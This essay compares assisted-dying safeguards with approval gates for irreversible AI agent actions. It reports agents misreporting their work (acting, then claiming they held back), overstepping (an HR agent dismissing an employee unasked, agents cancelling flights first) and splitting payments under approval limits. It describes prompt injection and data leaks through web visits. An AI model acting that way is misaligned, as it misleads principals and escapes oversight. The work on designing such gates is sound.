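# What assisted-dying safeguards teach about authorizing irreversible actions by AI agents

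## How assisted-dying safeguards work, and what makes an AI agent's action irreversible

In assisted dying, a clinician either ends a patient's life at the patient's request (euthanasia) or supplies the means for the patient to do so. Where it is legal, the clinician may go ahead only after a series of checks on the patient's condition, the request and the clinician's own judgment. Their designers had to plan for uncertainty, because a doctor cannot be sure that a request is free and settled or that a prognosis is right. Nobody can correct a mistaken approval once the patient has died.

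AI agents, meaning AI systems that act by running code, sending messages or moving money, raise the same problem with lower stakes but far more often. Someone has to decide, with incomplete information, whether an agent may delete a folder or pay an invoice. The procedures in assisted-dying laws might carry over to these decisions, and there is a long record of their use to study. Oregon's law took effect in 1997, the Dutch law in 2002 and the Canadian law in 2016.

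### Three legal models

In Oregon, a doctor prescribes a lethal dose and the patient takes it; the doctor may not legally administer it. The patient must be an adult, be able to make and communicate health care decisions, and have an illness that will cause death within six months. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the patient must ask aloud twice, at least 15 days apart, and once in writing before two witnesses. The prescribing doctor and a consulting doctor must both confirm the diagnosis, the prognosis and the patient's capacity to decide. If either suspects that a mental disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, the patient must first have a psychological examination. The patient must also wait 48 hours between the written request and the prescription. Since 2020, patients who would die before a waiting period ended have been exempt from it.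 According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 637 people received prescriptions in 2025 and 400 died from taking the medication, about 1.0% of all deaths in the state. Of the 400 who died, 42 had prescriptions from earlier years, and of the 637 who received prescriptions, 100 died of natural causes without taking the drug.

In the Netherlands the doctor usually administers the drugs, and doing so is still a crime. A doctor escapes liability only by meeting six due care criteria and reporting the death to the municipal pathologist. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which examine every reported case afterwards, publish the criteria in English. In slightly shortened form, the doctor must:

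1. be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered;
2. be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement;
3. have informed the patient about their situation and prognosis;
4. have concluded, together with the patient, that no reasonable alternative exists;
5. have consulted at least one other, independent doctor, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion on the four points above;
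6. carry out the act with due medical care and attention.

Some of the requirements are factual, such as whether the doctor consulted a colleague. But whether a request is voluntary, suffering is unbearable or an alternative is reasonable depends on the doctor's conviction. For these, the committees ask only whether she could reasonably have reached that conviction, given how she investigated and reasoned, according to the *Jaarverslag 2025*, the Dutch-language annual report of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie. Patients have no right to euthanasia, and doctors don't have to provide it. The committees received 10,341 reports in 2025, or 6% of all deaths in the country, according to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%; Fifth fewer mental health-related requests* (2026).

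Canada allows medical assistance in dying, or MAID. Here too a clinician, either a doctor or a nurse practitioner, nearly always performs the act. The person does not need to be expected to die within six months. They must have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability, an advanced and irreversible decline in capability, and enduring suffering that they find intolerable and that nothing acceptable to them would relieve. Two practitioners assess eligibility. If death is not "reasonably foreseeable", at least 90 days must pass between the start of the first assessment and the act, and the assessors must either have expertise in the condition or consult someone who does. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) recorded 16,499 MAID deaths in 2024, or 5.1% of all deaths. Those were still the newest national figures on the law's tenth anniversary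 in June 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada*).

The Canadian rules may soon change. In October 2026 the justice minister introduced Bill C-41 to amend them (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). The bill would permanently exclude people whose only condition is a mental illness from assisted dying, and would permit advance requests where a province or territory allows them (Magennis and Carlson, 2026, *Breaking down Bill C-41*).

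The percentages give little more than a sense of scale. Oregon limits assisted dying to people with about six months to live and the two countries do not, so the gap between 1% and 6% doesn't measure how careful each place is.

### Agents, tool calls and actions nobody can take back

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but a workable one is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, using other programs or messaging other agents. This definition comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A tool call is a single action taken with a tool, such as running one command or sending one message. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for, such as a shop owner whose agent pays the suppliers.

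The parallel with a patient is imperfect. In assisted dying, the patient makes the request and bears the result. A principal often asks only for a broad outcome, the agent comes up with the particular action, and the harm may fall on a third party, such as a customer whose records the agent deletes.

An action is irreversible here if, once the agent has carried it out, nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. Suppose a principal tells an agent to free up disk space and it deletes a folder of customer records. If there is a backup from last night, an engineer can restore the folder in an hour. Without a backup, the same command destroys the records permanently. If an agent pays an invoice into the wrong account, the principal no longer controls the money, and getting it back depends on a bank's procedures and possibly on a stranger's honesty. An agent that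 posts a password on a public website can take the post down a minute later, but it can't delete the copies other people have made. The principal can change the password, though that doesn't undo whatever an intruder did with it in the meantime. If the agent posts a medical file instead, the principal has no similar way to make the copies useless.

Death does not come in degrees, whereas "acceptable cost" plainly does, and someone has to decide how much cost is acceptable and to whom.

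Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models and estimated that 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This first estimate is useful but rough, because Claude classified each call from its context alone. It could not tell whether a backup existed elsewhere in the customer's systems, or whether a trade was real or part of a test. The share of agents that sometimes do something irreversible could also be much higher than 0.8%, because the sample counts calls rather than agents. A coding session with hundreds of small file edits contributes hundreds of calls, most of them presumably easy to reverse, while an agent that sends one payment contributes one. The data also date from late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, and Anthropic expected riskier and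 more independent uses to become more common.

### Two ways for a gate to go wrong

A gate is the set of checks an action must pass before a person or an AI agent carries it out. The Dutch gate includes the consultation with an independent doctor but not the committee's review, which happens after the patient has died. For an AI agent, the gate might be a fixed rule, a second AI model that inspects each proposed action, a person who clicks "approve", or some combination.

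Any gate can err by approving an action it should have stopped, or by refusing or delaying an action that was fine. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that get through, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the gate stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of which nobody should carry out. A gate that lets 2 of those 10 through and stops 99 of the other 990 has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Delay needs its own measurement, because neither rate shows when the gate approves an action too late for it to be useful.

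When an act is irreversible, people naturally worry about wrong approvals and tighten every safeguard. Dutch authorities explicitly reasoned this way in a case described in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022). A doctor had relied on a written request that a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia had made years earlier and later amended. The review committee found the request's clauses contradictory and held that the doctor should have erred on the side of caution because ending a life is irreversible. A disciplinary board also cited irreversibility when it insisted that such a document be unambiguous.

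But this kind of caution harms some patients in assisted dying. Those who are eligible but are refused or told to wait go on suffering in the meantime, and some die before they are approved. In Canada in 2024, 4,017 people who had asked for assisted dying died of another cause before receiving it.

That figure includes more than wrongful delays. The most common explanation practitioners gave, in 1,661 cases, was that the person never chose a date, and Health Canada points to research suggesting that approval alone can relieve distress by restoring a sense of control. But in 1,502 cases the person had qualified and died before the scheduled day. In 752 the person died before both assessments were complete, with a median of seven days between request and death. Practitioners also recorded 107 cases in which the patient lost the capacity to consent and had not signed the waiver that would have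 allowed the procedure anyway. These groups can overlap, because a practitioner could give more than one reason, and some of the 752 would presumably have been found ineligible. Many people also asked very late. Nobody can tell from the figures how many of them a quicker procedure would have reached in time, but the number is unlikely to be zero.

These cases complicate the usual argument for strictness, which is that wrongly refusing a request is less serious than wrongly approving one because the person can ask again. Often they can, but a refusal becomes as irreversible as an approval if the patient dies waiting or can no longer consent. Agents face deadlines too. If a security fix has to wait for someone to approve it in the morning, an intruder may have all night to copy the database. Most false alarms do much less harm, perhaps taking a minute of somebody's attention, but those minutes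 can add up when an agent makes thousands of tool calls.

### What kind of evidence there is

Almost all the evidence on assisted dying comes from official counts, reviews of individual cases and court rulings. There are almost no controlled experiments, and an ethics board would probably not let researchers randomly assign dying patients to a longer wait or to one assessor instead of two. Researchers can compare places, or one place before and after a change in the law, but the places or periods also differ in many other ways.

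The counts also cover approvals much better than refusals, which makes wrong refusals harder to find. In Oregon, doctors do not have to report a request that never leads to a prescription, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act Requirements*. The agency does not investigate whether patients met the criteria, and it destroys the source documents about a year after each annual report, so nobody can check later. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie publish no figure for requests that doctors turned down, and their coordinating chair writes that these may outnumber the ones doctors granted. Canada does collect refusals (1,327 people found ineligible in 2024), but Health Canada warns that many practitioners may not report a request if they never began a formal assessment.

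Case reviews and rulings are more detailed, since they record what the doctor knew and why she acted. But they don't provide rates, and they don't always resolve a case. The dementia case passed through five bodies over four years. The review committee and two disciplinary boards faulted the doctor, but the Supreme Court then quashed the disciplinary sanction. Buijsen considers both of the Supreme Court's judgments in the case fundamentally flawed.

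There is a lot of usage data for agents, but it covers a short period. Besides the tool-call study, Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, from around 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. Both datasets come from one company's products, and neither counts gate errors. Even apparently simple quantities are hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls had some human involvement, but manual checks showed that Claude had sometimes identified a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

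There are also some experiments on agents. A researcher can give an agent the same task hundreds of times, with and without a gate, on a disposable copy of the data. Researchers studying assisted dying can never run comparable experiments. A test environment alone cannot show whether an agent would behave the same way on the real data.

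## Deciding which actions need authorization

Nobody can examine every action with equal care, so an authorization process has to start by sorting actions into those that need approval and those that don't. People and software both make mistakes at this step, and the mistakes are easy to overlook because an action wrongly classed as harmless never reaches the checks that might have stopped it.

### The six-month prognosis

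Oregon's six-month rule selects patients by a forecast of how long they will live. According to the Oregon Health Authority, 24 of the 400 people who died from taking the medication in 2025 had lived more than six months after receiving the prescription. Since 1998, the total is 172 of 3,691, or 4.7%.

The 2025 figure, 6%, is only a minimum for the doctors' error rate among people who took the medication, because taking it removes the evidence of how long they would otherwise have lived. Most patients act quickly, with a median of 24 days from first request to death. A patient who takes the medication in the third week might otherwise have died in the fourth or lived two more years, and nobody can find out which. The figure also leaves out everyone who didn't take the medication, such as someone who kept it and lived for years, or a patient whose doctor refused a prescription because death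 seemed too far off and who died two months later. For 179 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, the agency did not yet know whether they had taken the medication.

Forecasts for other seriously ill patients show the problem better. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts with actual survival for 98,187 people in London who had urgent-care plans. Clinicians were right 74% of the time when they predicted "days" and 83% when they predicted a year or more, but only 32% when they predicted "months", which the researchers took to mean 60 to 364 days. About 30% of the patients given "months" died sooner, and the researchers counted 37% as living longer than a year.

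That 37% is probably too high. The totals add up only if the researchers counted everyone still alive in April 2021 as having survived more than a year, including people whose forecast was only a few months old. The figure also varies by disease, from 23% for cancer to 54% for dementia and frailty, and most of Oregon's patients have cancer. Still, six months falls in the range where clinicians' forecasts are least accurate. New Zealand also has a six-month rule, and all the practitioners interviewed for *Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019* called it the hardest criterion to apply.

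Forecasts can also be reliable and still miss most of the people they should identify. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, doctors who predicted death within a week were right 94 times out of 122. But 251 patients died within a week, so the doctors had identified only 37% of them. The gap may be wider at six months. In *Understanding the Utility of Less Than Six-Month Prognosis Using Administrative Data*, which covers American nursing-home residents with cancer, only 13.7% of those who died within six months had a forecast of less than six months on record, though some doctors may have expected the death without recording it. Doctors who approve only the clearest cases will make few wrong approvals but turn away many people who qualify.

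### Canada's two tracks

Canada used to allow assisted dying only if a person's natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". After a Quebec court struck that condition down, Parliament kept the phrase in 2021 but changed its purpose. Practitioners now use the phrase to decide which safeguards apply, as explained in *The Interpretation and Role of “Reasonably Foreseeable” in MAiD Practice* (2022) from CAMAP, the national association of assisted-dying clinicians. People whose death is reasonably foreseeable are on Track 1 and everyone else is on Track 2, with the same eligibility criteria for both.

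Some safeguards apply to everyone. Department of Justice Canada's *Legislative Background* to the 2021 bill lists the two assessments, a written request signed before an independent witness, and the right to withdraw at any time. Track 2 adds the rules on expertise and the 90-day minimum, and also requires practitioners to offer consultations with services such as counselling, disability support and palliative care. The practitioners must also agree that the person has seriously considered the other ways of relieving the suffering.

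Canada's two assisted-dying tracks differ in how many years of life a wrong approval could take away and in how hard the case is to judge. Death is irreversible on both, so irreversibility can't explain why they get different levels of scrutiny.

Health Canada reports that in 2024, practitioners found 2.9% of people on Track 1 ineligible (587 of 20,399), compared with 26.0% on Track 2 (321 of 1,233). Another 903 requests ended before anyone assigned a track, including 419 in which the person was found ineligible. These requests can't explain the gap between the tracks, because even if all 419 belonged on Track 1 and the other 484 on Track 2, the ineligible shares would be 4.8% and 18.7%.

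The ninefold difference doesn't prove that the stricter track catches more unsuitable requests, because the people on the two tracks differ before anyone applies a rule. Someone close to death from cancer nearly always has a serious, incurable illness, and only 21 people on Track 1 failed that criterion. On Track 2, 153 did, and 186 were not in an advanced state of irreversible decline. The most common problem on Track 1 was that people were not capable of making decisions about their health, which applied to 281 of them. With more time and expertise, assessors on Track 2 may well find some ineligible requests that a quicker assessment would miss. Finding out how many would require comparing similar cases under both procedures, which the published counts don't allow.

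The boundary between the tracks is also imprecise. The law sets no time limit, and CAMAP advises clinicians to read "foreseeable" as "predictable". According to Western Standard, family physician Ramona Coelho told a parliamentary committee that some assessors take the term to mean weeks or months and others five years. Coelho was citing interviews with just over 20 assessors, which can't show how common either reading is. The two practitioners don't have to agree on the track, because the one who will carry out the procedure decides.

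Patients can affect the decision too. Under CAMAP's guidance, a clear intention to refuse antibiotics or stop eating may be enough to make a death foreseeable. In *Mapping MAiD Discordance*, an interview study of bereaved relatives, a son says clinicians moved his father to Track 1 after he stopped eating and left an infection untreated. The father died months earlier than planned, and the son never understood why the track had changed. This is one relative's account, and the clinicians may have had good reasons. But people have a reason to try to qualify for a faster route whenever there is one. An agent that needs approval for payments above $1,000 could likewise split a $5,000 invoice into six payments, with no bad intent, just to get the task done.

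A fixed time limit would leave less room for interpretation. According to the Parliament of Canada, Alberta passed a law in May 2026 that would restrict assisted dying to people whose death is foreseeable within 12 months, but it still had to be proclaimed before taking effect. Assessors there would then have the same trouble as doctors in Oregon predicting how long patients will live.

### Sorting an agent's tool calls

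Sorting an agent's actions usually starts with whether anyone can undo them. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends three tiers. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. The advice is sensible, but customers must work out which actions belong in each tier.

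If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, a person approving every call would read 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one, which is a strong reason to sort calls before asking for approval. But the estimate is fragile because, for privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't check Claude's labels against the underlying calls. Small labelling errors matter when the share is this small. If Claude wrongly marked 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 0.8% would be mislabelled. Any irreversible calls that Claude missed would raise the true figure. Anthropic also couldn't reconstruct what a series of calls added up to.

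*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) provides the most detailed sorting scheme so far, with five reversibility classes and a suggested policy for each. The examples below partly follow the paper's.

| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
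| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table that the agent can remove again | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act without authorization |

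Each tool starts in the class that fits the worst thing it can do. Fixed rules then lower the class for particular uses known to be harmless, such as a preview that leaves the file unchanged. The absence of an alarming word isn't enough to lower the class, because a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data but can call a function that writes it. Software applies the rules without using an AI model and treats any unrecognized call as irreversible.

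Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools this way, with help from AI, and put 62% in the no-effect class and 21.5% in the irreversible class. The 21.5% is far above 0.8% partly because they counted each tool once, however rarely agents use it, and rated it by its worst use.

The evaluation gives little reason to trust the individual labels. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the code follows them. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had suggested. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Of the 31 tools originally labelled restorable, which an agent could use without asking, one kept that label. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change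 or who could reverse it. One coauthor working from AI suggestions can't establish which label is right, but the disagreement shows that the written definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation, much like "reasonably foreseeable".

Relying on the toolmakers' own descriptions is not obviously better. Toolmakers give many tools hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes, the result differed from their own label for 118 of 481 tools. Ten tools they considered irreversible had a read-only hint.

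### Context and chains

A tool's name often isn't enough to classify an action. Closing a browser tab, for example, can permanently erase unsaved text. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor. Similarly, classifying a folder deletion requires knowing whether a backup exists, is complete and still works.

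A series of steps can be irreversible even when each step looks safe. An agent can delete either the original or the backup of some data without losing anything, but deleting both destroys the data. An agent can also leak data through steps that appear only to read it. If it looks up a customer list and then opens a web page whose address contains the customers' names, neither step changes a record, but whoever runs the website now has the names.

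To catch the second kind of chain, Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks whether an agent has read data during the session. Once it has, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The researchers tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by counting where each type of gate would have required approval. In some runs, someone had attacked the agent by hiding instructions in text it would read. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks.

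| Gate | Harmful actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Asks before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Also tracks the session | 29 | 1,904 |

The 11 extra catches took only nine extra requests, but all 11 depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the session-tracking gate caught 18 again. The replay also included only the 29 of 47 successful attacks that the researchers could trace. Nobody had to answer the requests, so the replay doesn't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions. The burden was also heavy, at about 1.6 requests per harmless run. Looking only at severity would have cut the requests by 43% but let most of the harmful actions through.

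### Making the action reversible

Nothing can make an assisted death reversible, but an engineer can often redesign an agent's action so that it can be undone. The agent can move a folder to a trash area that empties after 30 days, hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or save a copy of a file before editing it.

The reversibility scheme classes a private file edit as restorable if the software saves a copy and confirms it before making the edit. If the copy fails, the edit counts as irreversible and has to wait. Waghmare and Sufi tried this on four test files. Restoring the copy worked every time when nobody had changed the file since, but when a colleague had edited it, restoring erased the colleague's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's changes if they were in a separate paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged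 for a person to resolve. A good undo therefore has to check for later edits before restoring a file.

In the recorded runs, saving copies removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests. Most of those runs were customer-service tasks with few file edits, so a coding agent would presumably benefit more. Copies take up space, may contain sensitive data, and help only if someone notices the mistake before they expire. A saved copy can't undo a disclosure, so the scheme doesn't let anyone lower a disclosure's class. But where a reliable undo is possible, building it is usually better than adding an approval step, because the undo still works when the person approving makes a mistake.

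### A rule for deciding

Reversibility alone is a poor basis for approval. An appointment reminder is irreversible once the agent has sent it, and almost always harmless. Taking a hospital's booking system offline is reversible and could do serious harm within an hour. A workable rule also has to consider how large the harm could be and who would suffer it:

1. Look for an undo that someone has tested. The principal must be able to use it without outside help, without erasing later work, and before an outsider has seen or acted on the result. If nobody has tested it, assume there is none.
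2. If there is no undo, try to redesign the action so that there is one, then judge the new version.
3. Estimate the worst realistic loss that would remain. Include harm done before the undo takes effect and anything that earlier steps in the session have made possible.
4. If only the principal would bear the loss, let the agent proceed below a limit that the principal has set, and ask above it.
5. If someone else could suffer a real loss, ask even when the amount is below the limit.

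The limit in step 4 can be calculated. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the share of such actions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones the approver would catch, *L* the loss from a wrong action and *c* the cost of asking. Suppose one action in 500 is wrong, the approver catches 80% of those, and each request takes $2 of the approver's time. The limit is then $2 / (0.002 × 0.8), or $1,250. It should apply to the total for a task, so that splitting a payment doesn't avoid it. A principal who doesn't know how often the agent is wrong should start with a much lower limit and raise it as evidence comes in.

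The calculation does not work for step 5, because a principal who saves $2 by not asking has no right to weigh that saving against a customer's loss. Under this rule an agent can send routine appointment reminders on its own, but it has to ask before emailing a patient's medical file, even to an address it has used before.

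## Establishing that the request is genuine

Asking for approval helps only if the answer comes from the right person and that person understands what they are agreeing to. Assisted-dying laws use separate tests to check this. Doctors can verify some from dates and signatures, but others depend on what happens when no doctor is present.

### The tests in Oregon

These are the main requirements in the Oregon State Legislature's *Chapter 127*, with the weak point of each:

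| Test | What Oregon requires | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Two doctors judge that the patient can make and communicate health care decisions | Capacity can change from day to day |
| Information | The doctor explains the diagnosis, prognosis, risks, probable result and alternatives, and checks again just before prescribing | A doctor can show that she explained more easily than that the patient understood |
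| Voluntariness | Both doctors judge that the patient is acting freely | Pressure usually happens elsewhere |
| Persistence | The patient asks aloud twice and once in writing, and the doctor offers a chance to withdraw | Someone under steady pressure will also ask twice |
| Witnesses | Two people watch the patient sign and vouch for capacity and free choice | They vouch only to the best of their knowledge |

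At least one witness must not be a relative, an heir, or an owner or employee of the facility treating the patient. The other witness can be an heir.

Capacity is harder to judge than Oregon's short definition suggests. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a systematic review, describes it as a matter of degree that depends on the decision, with riskier decisions requiring stronger evidence of capacity. A patient might be able to choose a painkiller and still be too ill to weigh a request to die.

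Withdrawing a request requires no capacity. An Oregon patient can do it at any time, in any manner and in any mental state.

### Coercion

Coercing someone into requesting life-ending medication is a serious felony in Oregon, but the law can be enforced only if someone notices the coercion. The prescribing doctor may barely know the family. Among people who died from taking the medication in 2025, the median relationship with the doctor had lasted four weeks.

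Doctors usually check for coercion by talking to the patient alone. Ryan Spielvogel, who directs aid-in-dying services in California, told British MPs that he gets the family out of the room and has never seen even a suspected case of coercion. Humanists UK, which supports legalization, reports his testimony in *Doctors tell assisted dying committee* (2025). An opposing commentary, the University of Strathclyde's *‘Too difficult’ or just too dangerous?*, argues that few people in Scotland disclose abuse to health professionals, even though staff are trained to detect it. It also estimates that the mandatory course for providers in Victoria, Australia, spends about five minutes of its six to eight hours on coercion.

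The disagreement is mostly about whether a frightened patient can fool a doctor. Spielvogel thinks people aren't good enough actors to do this. His experience is some evidence that crude coercion is rare, but a doctor who had missed several cases could sincerely give the same testimony. Successful coercion is recorded as an ordinary approval, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from the records.

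Influence also comes in milder forms. *Beyond coercion*, which draws on an ethnographic study in Vermont, argues that relations of care can muddle a patient's motives. Of the 400 people who died under Oregon's law in 2025, 159 had been concerned about burdening their family or caregivers. One may have been a considerate father, another may have had a resentful daughter, and a third may have been unable to afford help at home. The count doesn't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't measure coercion.

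### Two referrals and 637 prescriptions

Oregon's assisted-dying law requires a psychological examination when a doctor suspects that a patient's judgment is impaired. In 2025, 637 people received prescriptions under the law, and the Oregon Health Authority recorded two referrals for the examination. According to the BMJ Group's summary of a 25-year review, referrals averaged 28% of cases in the law's first three years, fell to 5% by 2003 and were 1% in 2022.

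Almost nobody who received a prescription in 2025 had been through this evaluation. Doctors reported referring two patients, both of whom went on to qualify. The total number of referrals is unknown because doctors don't have to report those that end in a refusal.

One explanation is that doctors are missing mental illness. The most direct evidence is old and small. *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying* (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, 2008) studied 58 Oregonians who had asked a doctor for aid in dying or contacted an advocacy organization about it. A psychologist interviewed them at home, using a questionnaire and a standard diagnostic interview. A psychiatrist then reviewed recordings of the interviews, mixed with 19 from terminally ill patients who had made no such request, without knowing which group each patient was in.

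Fifteen of the 58 participants met the study's criteria for depression. By the end of the study, 42 participants had died, 18 of whom had received a prescription. Three of those 18 had been depressed when interviewed, and all three took the prescribed drug and died within two months. None of the three had seen a mental health professional about their depression before joining the study. One then accepted treatment, and a psychiatrist documented that her depression had lifted before she died.

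Because this estimate comes from only 18 people, the true share of patients with depression could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. Only 28% of the eligible clients whom the advocacy organization told about the study took part, and depressed people may have been more or less willing than others to participate. But even 4% of 637 patients would be about 25 people with depression, compared with two recorded referrals.

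The other explanation is that most patients with impaired judgment drop out or are refused long before they would receive a prescription. Ganzini has estimated that of every 1,000 Oregonians who die, 100 seriously consider assisted dying, 10 explicitly ask for it and one dies that way. MDedge reported this estimate when Oregon had recorded 208 assisted deaths in total. In an earlier survey, Oregon doctors judged that 20% of 143 patients who asked for assisted dying were depressed, and none of the depressed patients they described received a prescription. Similarly, *Assisted dying in practice* (Scobie, Hutchings and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of all Dutch requests in 2015 did not end in an assisted death, compared with 58% of requests from people with psychiatric illness.

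Ganzini's sample fits this explanation too. On a scale from 0 to 10, the participants who got a prescription rated their current desire to die at 1.5 on average, while those who died without one had rated it at 4.7. Hospices may do some of the filtering, since 92% of the people who died under the law in 2025 were in hospice care. But Oregon doesn't record what that care involved, so nobody can tell how many of them were asked about their mood.

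Selection probably explains much of the low rate, because most people who reach a prescription do not seem to be depressed, but it doesn't explain the three patients in Ganzini's study. The doctors' survey may have missed more cases like theirs, since doctors could only report depression they had noticed. Clinical impressions have been wrong about this before. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a literature review for British doctors, describes a Dutch team who expected cancer patients asking for euthanasia to be less depressed than others, then found that depressed patients were four times as likely to ask.

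Referring more patients to psychiatrists wouldn't settle every case. A depressed patient can still qualify in Oregon if the depression isn't impairing her judgment, which psychiatrists find hard to establish. Ganzini and colleagues cite a survey of 321 Oregon psychiatrists in which only 6% were very confident they could tell in a single evaluation. In another survey, 58% of 290 American forensic psychiatrists thought major depression should automatically disqualify a patient.

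Hawaii is the only state that requires a mental capacity evaluation for every patient. According to the Hawaii Department of Health's *2025 Our Care, Our Choice Act (OCOCA) Annual Report* (2026), 17 professionals carried out these evaluations in 2025, 14 of them based on Oahu and none on Kauai, Molokai or Lanai. The department counts the 93 patients who received prescriptions but not those who failed the evaluation, so its figures don't show how many patients routine screening catches. Ganzini and colleagues suggest using a short questionnaire to decide who needs a full evaluation. That looks like the better design, at least where specialists are scarce.

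### The same tests for an agent

For an AI agent, the capacity test becomes mostly a test of authority. The gate has to check that someone entitled to order the action did order it and knew what it would do. Because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, the gate also has to trace the action back to the principal's own request.

Software can check a login or a spending limit far more reliably than a doctor can judge a patient's capacity to decide. Showing that the principal asked for a particular action is harder. Microsoft's red team, which looks for ways systems can fail, described a personnel department's agent that dismissed an employee when someone had asked only for advice on managing poor performance. Even if that person had full authority to dismiss people, they had not requested a dismissal.

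Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, who cite that case, propose pausing an agent when any of three things is missing:

- **Details.** "Give Sarah a bonus" leaves open which Sarah, how much and why.
- **Confirmation of the facts.** The agent may be relying on an out-of-date page, or may not know whether its last step worked.
- **Approval for this step.** The principal hasn't explicitly agreed to a binding commitment or a high-impact change. A written policy defines which actions count, so the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of the request.

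In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, software enforcing these rules blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorized ones. This improves on trusting the agent, but a miss rate of around 10% is still too high for irreversible actions.

A principal should also be able to stop an agent as easily as an Oregon patient can withdraw a request. But the agent needs a safe point to stop, because stopping immediately may be the worst choice if it has cancelled one flight and not yet booked the next.

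### Requests that an agent should not carry out

Ideally, an agent would notice an unclear request before it reached the gate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out, and the other differed by a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scored only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

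The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't. They did worse when the requested action was ambiguous, getting about 39% of pairs right on average.

The models were no more careful when a task involved changing data. They refused or asked in 63% of those tasks and 62% of tasks that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, 2.6% of those Liu and colleagues analyzed, the agent went ahead and then told the user it had held back, so the user might not know there was anything to repair.

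Small differences between models mean little because an AI pipeline wrote the tasks and each model tried each task once. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed, so bad tasks are unlikely to explain the overall result. However, models newer than those tested behave quite differently.

### What the agent saw and what it told the user

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some of those later models. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match the name. The researchers changed only what the search showed and counted how often agents took the irreversible action without asking. They used 16 such tasks and normally ran each agent 80 times for each kind of search result.

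| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents acted | 3 newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always opened the other record and never acted when the search gave a count of two. When it gave no sign of another record, they acted almost as if there were only one.

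The agent can't fix that last problem by being careful. If everything it can read is the same whether one record exists or two, it will act equally often in both cases unless it asks first. Zhao and colleagues prove this formally. A principal who approves the cancellation based on the agent's summary is no better informed than the agent, so whoever builds the search tool has to make it report when there are more matches.

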